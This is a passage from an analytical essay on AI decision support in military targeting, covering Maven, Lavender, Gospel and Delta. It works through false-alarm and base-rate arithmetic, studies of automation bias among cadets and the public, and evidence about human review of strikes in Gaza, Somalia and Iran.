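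Other figures vary widely. Whitworth said that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes during an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports a more modest gain in his agency's daily work, where analysts using computer vision sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year. That figure measures images, not staff, so it does not refute the hundredfold claim, but it is a better guide to performance outside exercises. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Even the number of strikes in Iran is weak evidence of AI's effect, because hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI", as Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and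 the Age of AI Warfare*.

A small, well-trained staff can probably run this process with Maven in an exercise, but the published evidence does not show that one soldier can replace 100 in a war.

### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel and Ukraine built their best-known systems for different jobs. Outsiders know less about these systems than about Maven. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it is often hard to tell which technologies such systems contain or what part they played in a particular attack.

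Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch described it in September 2024 as processing surveillance data to produce lists of them. A camera can show a building, but the building's military value usually depends on who uses it or what is inside, so the software has to combine images with other intelligence. A correct recommendation can also become wrong if the people who made the building a target leave.

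Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The software learned the characteristics of known members of armed groups and then searched the rest of the population for them. It has to infer membership from signs such as contacts and changes of phone, because membership can't be observed directly, as a tank can. A militant's brother, or a neighbour who has fled several times, may show some of the same signs. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify people as terrorists and describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

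Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared picture of the battlefield. Drone crews, observers and other sources add what they find to a digital map that units elsewhere can use. A gunner may learn about a vehicle that another brigade's drone has just filmed. Much of Delta's value comes from this sharing, which would help even if people identified every vehicle themselves. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because if a crew marks a tractor as a gun, every unit with access to the map may see a gun. Three officers may then repeat the report without any of them having confirmed it.

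### Where to set the threshold

A score leads to a recommendation only after someone sets the threshold it must reach. One of Abraham's sources told him that the number of people Lavender marked depended on where officers set that threshold. With the same software and data, lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also wrongly flags more people or objects, while raising it reduces both.

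Suppose a drone survey records 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. The table gives invented but plausible results for three thresholds. The detection rate is the share of military objects the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects it flags.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real targets flagged | Real targets missed | False positives | Share of flags that are real |
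|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds seven more real targets but adds 990 false positives. This may be acceptable if a flag only sends a drone back for another look, but it is much harder to defend if the flags go straight to an officer choosing strikes. At half an hour per check, reviewers would also need 791 hours at the low threshold, compared with about 85 at the high one. A headquarters without enough reviewers may do better with a higher threshold, because careful checks on 169 objects can be more useful than quick looks at 1,582.

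Commanders also need to know whether they can trust the scores. If a system is *calibrated*, about 90 of every 100 labels it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system reported 90 percent confidence but was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, according to a general quoted by Military Times. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Raising the threshold to 90 percent gives little protection against the errors of such a system.

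### Why most flags can be false

At the medium threshold, 85 percent of the system's flags are wrong, even though it detects 90 percent of military objects and falsely flags only 5 percent of harmless ones. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of all objects that are military, is low. Of 10,000 objects, only 100 are military, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless objects, which is 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are therefore correct.

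An accuracy figure can hide this. The system classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could advertise 95 percent accuracy, even though a system that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

The same software's flags are correct much more often where targets are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, it would flag 900 of them along with 450 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. In her interview with Bateman, Manson says some US planners reason this way about a war with China. They would accept weaker algorithms at sea because they expect civilian ships to have left the area and almost everything still there to be hostile. Their reasoning depends on the civilian ships having left, and even then the software could flag a friendly vessel.

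A second check can greatly raise the share of flagged objects that are real targets. If another system with the same rates examines the 585 flagged objects, it keeps 81 of the 90 real targets and about 25 of the 495 false ones. The share that is real rises from 15 to about 77 percent, but nine more real targets are missed, for a total of 19.

That result requires the two checks' errors to be independent. If the second system is a copy of the first and uses the same images, it will approve all 585 and the share will stay at 15 percent. Real cases fall between these two extremes. Suppose 99 of the false positives are dummy vehicles that both systems always misidentify as real, while the second check passes only 5 percent of the other 396. About 119 false positives would then remain alongside the 81 real targets, and the share of real targets would be about 41 percent.

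Radar or a source on the ground may catch a camera's errors because they depend on different evidence. A second analyst who sees the same image with the machine's yellow box already on it is less independent, since automation bias can pull that analyst towards the machine's label. Asking for the analyst's opinion before showing the box would give a better check but take more time.

### Published accuracy figures

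Few accuracy figures are public, and those that are measure different things.

| Date | System and conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Maven, a week after combat trials began | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Early deployments | Maven, drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson's book |
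| 2021 | Experimental Air Force system, real conditions | About 25% accuracy | Military Times |
| By February 2024 | Maven | About 60%, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Military Times, citing Bloomberg |
| By February 2024 | Human analysts | 84% | Military Times, citing Bloomberg |

The two early results for Maven could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The 80 percent could be the share of objects that the algorithm named correctly, while Manson's figure concerns the share of detections that were wrong. In the example above, a system found 90 percent of the military objects although most of its flags were false. Neither report gives enough detail to show whether the two results are compatible.

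The 60 percent figure is older than it often appears. Military Times used it in the present tense in a March 2026 article on the Iran war, attributing it to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop summarised that report on 29 February 2024, so the tests took place before then, and before Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks in November 2024. The gap between Maven and the analysts was large at the time, but it is poor evidence about the models in use two years later. The figure also leaves out how often the system flagged harmless objects, which the base-rate example shows to be essential.

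No newer public test appears to have replaced it. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the NGA has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven. The agency's own description of its work, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, claims "high accuracy". An NGA official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* preferred to judge the year by the models' speed, and said that delays had improved by 80 percent. Faster detection is useful, but it does not show whether more of the detections are correct. Maven's models have probably improved since 2024, as vision models in general have, but nobody outside the programme can tell by how much without detection and false-alarm rates for particular objects and conditions.

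### Snow, camouflage and old records

A vision model is trained on the pictures its engineers had, so it may fail on scenes that look different. Much of Maven's early training data showed deserts. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not ready for snow or tanks, Manson says in the interview with Bateman. The US team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the models improved. According to Probasco, soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with developers to fix it. Retraining needs examples of the new conditions, so a model is likely to be weakest at the start of a war in an unfamiliar place.

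Camouflage is a harder problem because the enemy can respond to each improvement. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He was talking about his own field, not Maven. If camouflage halved the detection rate in the earlier example, the system would find 45 of the 100 military objects and still flag 495 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct. Lowering the threshold might recover some of the hidden vehicles, but the system would also flag more lorries and sheds. Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting works better in large offensives, where the targets are in the open.

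Better image recognition does not correct an outdated record. A model may recognise a building correctly and the coordinates may be exact, while the database still lists a headquarters that moved out years ago. According to CNN's sources, preliminary findings on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to a record of this kind. Checking the target again in the same database would repeat the mistake. A date on every entry would at least show the reviewer how old the information is, and a recent image or a search for the building's current name could reveal the change before anyone approved a strike.

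## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

An officer will catch an outdated record or a mislabelled lorry only if they are still willing to question the machine's output. Psychologists who study automation distinguish two errors that people make when they don't question it. In an error of *commission*, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on the mislabelled lorry. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If the software doesn't flag a launcher, people may never look at that part of the image. If it shows no warning about a school next to the target, an officer may treat that as clearance to strike.

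Errors of commission are easier to test than errors of omission, because researchers can give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. The main experiments on military tasks measure only errors of commission, but omissions may be just as common. In the earlier threshold example, software at the medium setting missed ten of 100 military objects, and a reviewer who sees only flagged objects cannot find those ten.

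Rejecting good advice can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the ship's correct identification of the plane.

### The aircraft experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, a task that a junior soldier might do. Each person had either ten or seven seconds to decide. The survey ran in 2022 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In Russia and China, only city dwellers took part.

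People first did five untimed practice rounds, learning after each one whether they were right, and then did ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, a "team member" recommended an answer after people had given their own, and they could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In about one in nine rounds, people received no advice and their first answer stood.

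People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised that share by less than two percentage points. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people most often, but when advisers were still in testing, the AI persuaded people more often than the human did.

The paper's title comes from a finding about people's prior knowledge of AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better balanced. The fall at the top is based on fewer people than the rise, because three-quarters of the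 sample scored below about 0.31 on the index, which runs to 1.

Switching is also a loose measure of bias because it includes people who used the advice well by changing a wrong answer to a right one. Most people were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The results for people who did poorly in practice are better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

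### Cadets and the public

In May 2025 the same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin, of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the test to 236 cadets there. They had emailed 529 students in a compulsory course and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points for finishing the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger.

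The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a person could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, they had completely hidden one of the three identifying features, so nobody could tell whether the advice was right.

Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easy rounds with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures understate the problem because they include the rounds, about half, in which the AI's advice was right and no one could make this mistake. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. In a regression that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to it, the rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance,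 although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

### What the 44 percent counts

*What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. It calls this algorithm aversion, but the count almost certainly includes people who had agreed with the machine all along. If the figures were right, officers who ignore good software would be a much greater danger to an army than officers who obey bad software.

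The paper codes "following" advice as switching to it, so it never counts a person whose first answer already matched the advice. Excluding these cases would have kept them from distorting the figure, but the totals suggest that the researchers included them. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 516, which is too close to 524 for the researchers to have excluded the cases of agreement.

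About 258 of the 516 recommendations would have been correct, and the paper counts 229 of those as rejected. All 229 could be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers had been wrong almost nine times out of ten on easy pictures. During practice, they were right 77 percent of the time. At that rate, about 199 first answers would already have matched the correct advice, leaving 59 disagreements, so real rejections could make up at most 11 percent of the 516 trials. Cadets probably did worse under time pressure than in practice, but even if only 65 percent of their first answers were right, the maximum would be about 17 percent.

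The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. Including people who agreed with the machine is a bigger problem, because it undermines two of the paper's conclusions, that aversion is far more common than automation bias and that cadets are as prone to aversion as the public.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a cleaner method, counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Among these cases, *over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and *under-reliance* is the share of correct ones that they don't switch to. If cadets and the public were as accurate in the easy rounds as during practice, over-reliance by this measure would be roughly 10 percent for cadets and 35 percent for the public, a wider gap than the paper reports.

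Aversion to AI recommendations may well be common in other settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found people more often rely on AI too little than too much, and a study in which judges ignored useful recommendations about bail. It also warns that laboratory studies of people working outside their own field reveal little about how experts use such tools.

### What gets past a reviewer

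At the adjusted rates, about eight of every 100 wrong recommendations would lead a cadet to abandon a correct answer, compared with about 18 for a member of the public. Both groups would fail to catch more wrong recommendations than that, because some people make the same mistake as the machine on their own. The next table includes these cases, assuming that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds.

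| Of 100 wrong AI recommendations | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was already the same wrong one | 23 | 48 |
| First answer was right, but the person switched | 8 | 18 |
| Person kept the right answer | 69 | 34 |
| Wrong at the end | 31 | 66 |

The machine caused only the errors in the second row. Those in the first row would have happened without it, but a headquarters that relies on reviewers to stop wrong recommendations has to worry about both. Better advice from the software doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell the aircraft apart, so reviewers need practice identifying aircraft as well as lessons about AI.

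The number of wrong approvals is the number of wrong recommendations multiplied by the share that reviewers let through. In the earlier example, the medium threshold produced 585 flags, of which 495 were false. If reviewers passed only 8 percent of the false flags, they would approve about 40. Even if they also approved all 90 real targets, 31 percent of the approved list would be wrong. If they passed 18 percent of the false flags, about half the list would be wrong. Reviewers can therefore catch more than nine in ten errors and still approve a list with many false targets when most of the recommendations they receive are wrong.

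### From a survey to a headquarters

These rates are a poor guide to how many bad targets a real staff would approve. Participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which gave them something to defend. An analyst who sees a yellow box already drawn round an object has no first answer to defend, and so may follow wrong advice more often. The experiments were also short. Cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, too little time to get bored or to develop the trust that can come from using an adviser for weeks.

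The researchers made half of the advice wrong, so it was no better than a coin toss. An armed force would be unlikely to keep using such a system. People also had nothing at stake, since the cadets got their bonus marks for finishing, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly, and nobody's life depended on the answer. Real stakes could make people check more carefully or make them more willing to let the machine decide, so it is hard to say which way they would change the results.

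Matching three features of an aircraft against a guide is also unlike judging a building's use from intercepted calls. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI may not apply to another, and reassuring results may not carry over either. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The two groups also took the survey three years apart, one before chatbots became widespread and the other after. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because the pictures hadn't changed, though they accept that it explains some of the cadets' greater experience with AI.

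Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which users followed a wrong AI assistant about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would defer to it. Tripling the odds less than triples the rate, so 50 percent would become 75 percent, and the cadets' 8.3 percent would become about 21 percent. The civilians in the Wharton experiment used a different tool for a different task than the cadets did, so none of these figures should be treated as the general rate of automation bias.

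Tests with serving personnel have come closer to wartime conditions but haven't measured this error. In an experiment described by Breaking Defense (2026), the US Air Force deliberately put operators under stress, with tight deadlines for making a plan. Of one tool's plans, 97 percent were "viable and tactically valid", after its developers had cleaned and translated the briefing material. That figure rates the machine's plans and doesn't show whether a stressed officer would notice a bad one. Fatigue is an even bigger gap in the evidence. A commentary from the Modern War Institute, *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, argues that tired and overloaded leaders will turn to the machine's quick, confident answer. This is plausible, but measuring how much difference fatigue makes would require testing officers at the end of a long shift.

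### What officers say they trust

Senior officers decide which systems their staffs will use, so their trust matters even if they never look at a drone image. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College. His survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), used a *conjoint experiment*, in which each person rates several invented cases whose features vary at random. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature affects them on average.

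The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Nine features varied, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most: the highest number lowered it by 0.31 compared with the lowest, which is more than one full step. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than shared control, so more human involvement didn't always increase trust. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence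 than for strikes. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference, which doesn't fit well with the theory that officers embrace AI because they fear falling behind.

One officer wrote that any strike system without a human to hold accountable should be more than 95 percent accurate. None of the published accuracy figures for Maven reaches that level, although Maven keeps a person in the loop.

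Lushenko takes the results as evidence against the view that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers have demanding standards when they are given a system's precision and death toll. In a war, an officer has to decide before knowing how many civilians will die, and usually without a reliable figure for precision. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. He also presents it as a study of strategic decisions, but many of the hypothetical cases involve drones, strikes and other battlefield uses, so the findings may apply more to fielding a technology than to advising a president.

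People's stated views of AI may also be a poor guide to how they use it. The West Point cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people. Among cadets, disagreement exceeded agreement by about seven percentage points, while among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27. Yet once the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to, general attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

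### Why a better machine can get a worse check

Better software doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People have a reason to keep checking when they find a mistake every few minutes, but after 300 correct labels in a row they have learned to see checking as a waste of time.

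Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers miss 8 percent of them, so eight get through. A new version makes only 50 mistakes, but the reviewers relax and miss 18 percent, so nine get through. Halving the machine's errors reduces the number that get through only if the share that reviewers miss less than doubles. The difficult stage is when the machine is accurate enough that reviewers relax but still makes enough mistakes to need them. A still better version that made ten mistakes would let through no more than ten even if nobody checked, so sufficiently accurate software can make up for poor vigilance.

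Relying more on a better machine is often reasonable. In the older Pentagon figures, human analysts were right 84 percent of the time. If such an analyst does a yes-or-no task with a machine that is right 60 percent of the time, as Maven reportedly was, and their errors are unrelated, the analyst will be right in about 78 of every 100 disagreements and should usually overrule the machine. If the machine is instead right 99 percent of the time, it will be right in about 95 of every 100 disagreements, and an analyst who always defers to it will do better than one who never does. But the machine will be wrong in the other five, and the review exists to catch those errors. The analyst needs independent evidence to find them, because looking harder at the same image will mostly produce more mistaken objections.

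Reviewers in a headquarters may not know how accurate the machine is, because they rarely learn what an object really was. But they notice whether the machine agrees with them. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites experiments from 2021 in which people's reliance on an AI depended strongly on this agreement when they had little information about its accuracy. Most tanks in the open are easy for both analyst and machine to identify, so weeks of agreement about them could lead the analyst to trust the machine on a camouflaged vehicle, where it may be much less accurate.

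This could explain why the artillery targeter whom Manson described to GZERO Media kept clicking "accept". The targeter might have sensibly trusted a system that had proved reliable, or might have been clicking out of habit, regardless of what appeared on the screen. An observer could tell which only when the machine got something wrong.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest change is to have analysts record their own answer before the yellow box appears, which also reveals every disagreement. The aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, so they can't show how much it helped without a second group that saw the advice first. A research review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* supports the general idea, finding that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

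Asking reviewers for a blind judgement, made before they see the machine's recommendation, adds to their workload. One extra minute on each of 1,000 recommendations adds up to almost 17 hours. Some people will also stick to a hasty first answer when the machine is right. A headquarters short of staff could ask for blind judgements only on a random tenth of its recommendations and on all those concerning places near schools or hospitals. The random tenth would also show how often people and the machine disagree when neither has influenced the other.

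Telling people how reliable a system is helps only if the information is true. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. (The paper's summary table gives higher switching rates overall, so the difference between the two rates is more dependable than the rates themselves.) The matched sample of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The researchers regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed confidence, because a tested system ought to deserve more trust. But they had assigned the labels at random, and "extensively tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest. The cadets' attention to labels is useful if the label is accurate, but dangerous if, for example, a system tested in the desert is used in snow. A helpful label would give the date of the test and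 the system's record on the same kind of object in the same conditions.

Screen designers often propose that the software explain its recommendations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several designs by how much more often people followed the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Questions from the AI significantly improved this measure, but written explanations and a display of performance did not. For a suspected launcher, the AI might ask what else could have that shape, or what the analyst would expect to see nearby if it were real. Such questions give the analyst something to find out, whereas an analyst can simply agree with an explanation. The Modern War Institute commentary cites research in which people who leaned heavily on AI spent less time evaluating its explanations, so the people who most need explanations may be the least likely to read them. Questions might also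 lose their effect once an analyst has answered the same one hundreds of times.

Software can also hold back its advice in some cases. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* cites a 2023 experiment that improved the joint performance of people and AI by choosing when to show the AI's opinion. In targeting, the software could leave the model's label off the kinds of images it classifies poorly, but someone would first have to measure which kinds those are.

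*Seeded errors* test reviewers directly. The headquarters adds some recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue and records how many of them the reviewers approve. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The aircraft experiments were small seeded-error tests, since the researchers knew which advice was wrong. They show that the method can measure bias, but they don't show that regular seeding reduces it. It might, because people who expect mistakes have a reason to keep looking for them.

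A useful test needs more seeded errors than a commander might expect. A reviewer who catches all 30 seeds in a test could still be missing as many as 10 percent in the long run. Reliably distinguishing a team that misses 8 percent from one that misses 18 percent takes about 170 seeds per team. The seeds also have to look like the machine's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. In live operations, the software would have to withdraw every seed before an approval could reach a weapon. Exercises avoid that danger, but people who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

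Training has the most encouraging evidence, though the reason for the result is the least certain. Cadets made fewer than half as many automation-bias errors as the public, and Horowitz told Defense One that this suggests training could be effective for other military personnel. West Point had made people and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year, and it teaches all cadets to work with AI. But it also selects its students, drills them in making decisions and gives them a professional interest in telling aircraft apart. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training, and they say they can't prove what caused the difference. In their regression, only being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice; background in AI and practice scores did not. The survey's measure of AI knowledge therefore doesn't capture whatever protected the cadets.

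A short introductory course might do harm. In the nine-country survey, people with some background in AI switched their answers more often than people with almost none. A one-day course that teaches soldiers a little about AI could therefore make them more willing to follow the machine without making them better at judging when to. This inference is shaky because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Still, it is a reason to test how soldiers handle wrong recommendations rather than whether they can define machine learning.

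CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, recommends examinations and formal qualifications for people who use decision support in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and records of both software flaws and user mistakes. No trial has tested these proposals, but an army could run one cheaply. It could train a randomly chosen half of an intake, test everyone on the same mix of correct and deliberately wrong recommendations, and then train the other half. Repeating the test six months later, at the end of a night shift, would show whether the effect of the training had lasted.

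## What wartime use in Gaza, Somalia and Iran shows about human review

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many of those a reviewer accepts. No government is known to have published such a count from a war. The public evidence comes from anonymous officers, groups that record civilian deaths, and leaks about one American investigation. It is little help in estimating error rates, but it contains a good deal about the information reviewers had when they approved a target.

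### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known account of wartime review is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article on Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before approving the target, and reviewed dozens a day. He thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said their main check in that time was that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks.

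What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that a target is male catches only one kind of mistake, marking a woman as a target. A militant's brother passes the check, and so does a civil defence worker whose phone contacts resemble a militant's, whether the officer spends 20 seconds or an hour on it.

The officers also said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that a manual check of several hundred of them found about 90 percent were marked correctly. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Twenty reviewers working around the clock could spend 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people in about ten hours. At half an hour each, they would need more than five weeks. Nobody has shown that reviewers checked the whole list, or how many people on it the military attacked.

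The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Officers under pressure can ignore a directive, so the statement doesn't refute the testimony about practice. But six officers' accounts can't establish what happened in every unit or in every month of the war. The Guardian published the same officers' accounts, so its article doesn't independently corroborate them.

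Later reporting focused more on how much confidence commanders demanded before a strike. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Suppose, using an invented rate, that a single piece of intelligence wrongly confirms one in five of the people marked by mistake. Of 3,700 such people, one check would wrongly confirm about 740, while two independent checks would wrongly confirm about 148. In this example, a commander who dropped the second check would increase mistaken confirmations fivefold, even if reviewers applied the remaining check carefully.

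According to one of Abraham's sources, commanders also chose the score at which Lavender marked someone. Both decisions came before any reviewer opened a file. If this reporting is right, the commanders' standards partly caused the 20-second reviews, because a low threshold produces a long list and a weak corroboration rule leaves reviewers little to look up.

The two sides still disagree on whether Lavender's output was a list of targets or one entry in a database that analysts consulted. It is also unclear how common the 20-second check was, how long the practice lasted, and whether officers reviewed senior commanders' files more thoroughly. The military has not published the software's logs, which might settle much of this because they could show when a reviewer opened a file, what else they looked at, and when the approval came.

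### Somalia before and after Maven

The evidence from Somalia is quantitative, unlike the testimony from Gaza. US forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia received Maven's detection algorithms in December 2017, which allows a before-and-after comparison. Shabibi (2026) made that comparison in *Maven's dawn* for the monitoring group Airwars, which published it jointly with the news site The Intercept. The table below shows Shabibi's counts as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), with one calculated column added.

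| Period | Alleged US strikes | Minimum civilian deaths | Strikes with reported civilian harm | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before Maven arrived | 64 | 25 | About 1 in 7 | 0.39 |
| Two years after | 153 | 79 | More than 1 in 5 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike.

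The change in the share of harmful strikes may be real, but the sample is too small to be sure. About nine of the 64 strikes were harmful (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed during the "before" period. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Nine of the 24 months before Maven therefore fell under the looser rules. According to Shabibi's article, lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Each of these changes could increase civilian harm without any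 software. They also changed human review, since commanders could approve strikes that the near-certainty requirement would have forced them to reject.

The number of strikes partly reflects who was president. Common Dreams quotes a count, based on US Africa Command figures, of 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years in office and 63 in 2019 alone. Software may also have contributed to the increase, because Maven's purpose was to find more targets and strike them sooner. If it did, adjusting for the number of strikes would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The data can't show which explanation is right.

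It isn't clear how much the soldiers used Maven. According to the review of Manson's book, special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them, and the number of strikes the algorithms aided remains classified. The comparison is therefore between the years before and after Maven arrived, rather than between strikes with and without AI.

The two minimum death counts add up to 104 for four years, but Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That page counts only deaths with fair sourcing or US confirmation, so the newer analysis probably uses broader criteria. This would not matter much to the comparison if the same criteria applied to both periods.

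Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and The Intercept says it is almost impossible to establish AI's role when the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The article's narrower claim is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, since harm did not visibly fall, but harm might have been even worse without the software. Splitting the record at both March and December 2017 would be a better test. A jump in harm after March that stayed level after December would point to the rules, while a second jump in December would make Maven a more likely cause. A list of the strikes in which crews used the algorithms would be better evidence than splitting the record by date.

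### A van outside Barisha

In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's algorithm detected a vehicle some 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were driving their friend Barakat, a farm labourer, home. Barakat lost his right arm.

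The algorithm correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, which would count as a success in an accuracy test of the vision model. But the detection didn't show whether the people inside were fighters. The commander had to judge that during a raid, with little time to gather more information.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and never released the results of a second review that followed an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. Shabibi's account of the algorithm's role, which comes from Manson's book, doesn't include what the commander saw or thought, so we don't know how much delay another look would have caused or how much danger it might have posed to the soldiers.

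### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, or an average of one every 86 seconds. They struck 13,000 in the first month, or roughly 430 a day, which is less than half the first day's pace. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them.

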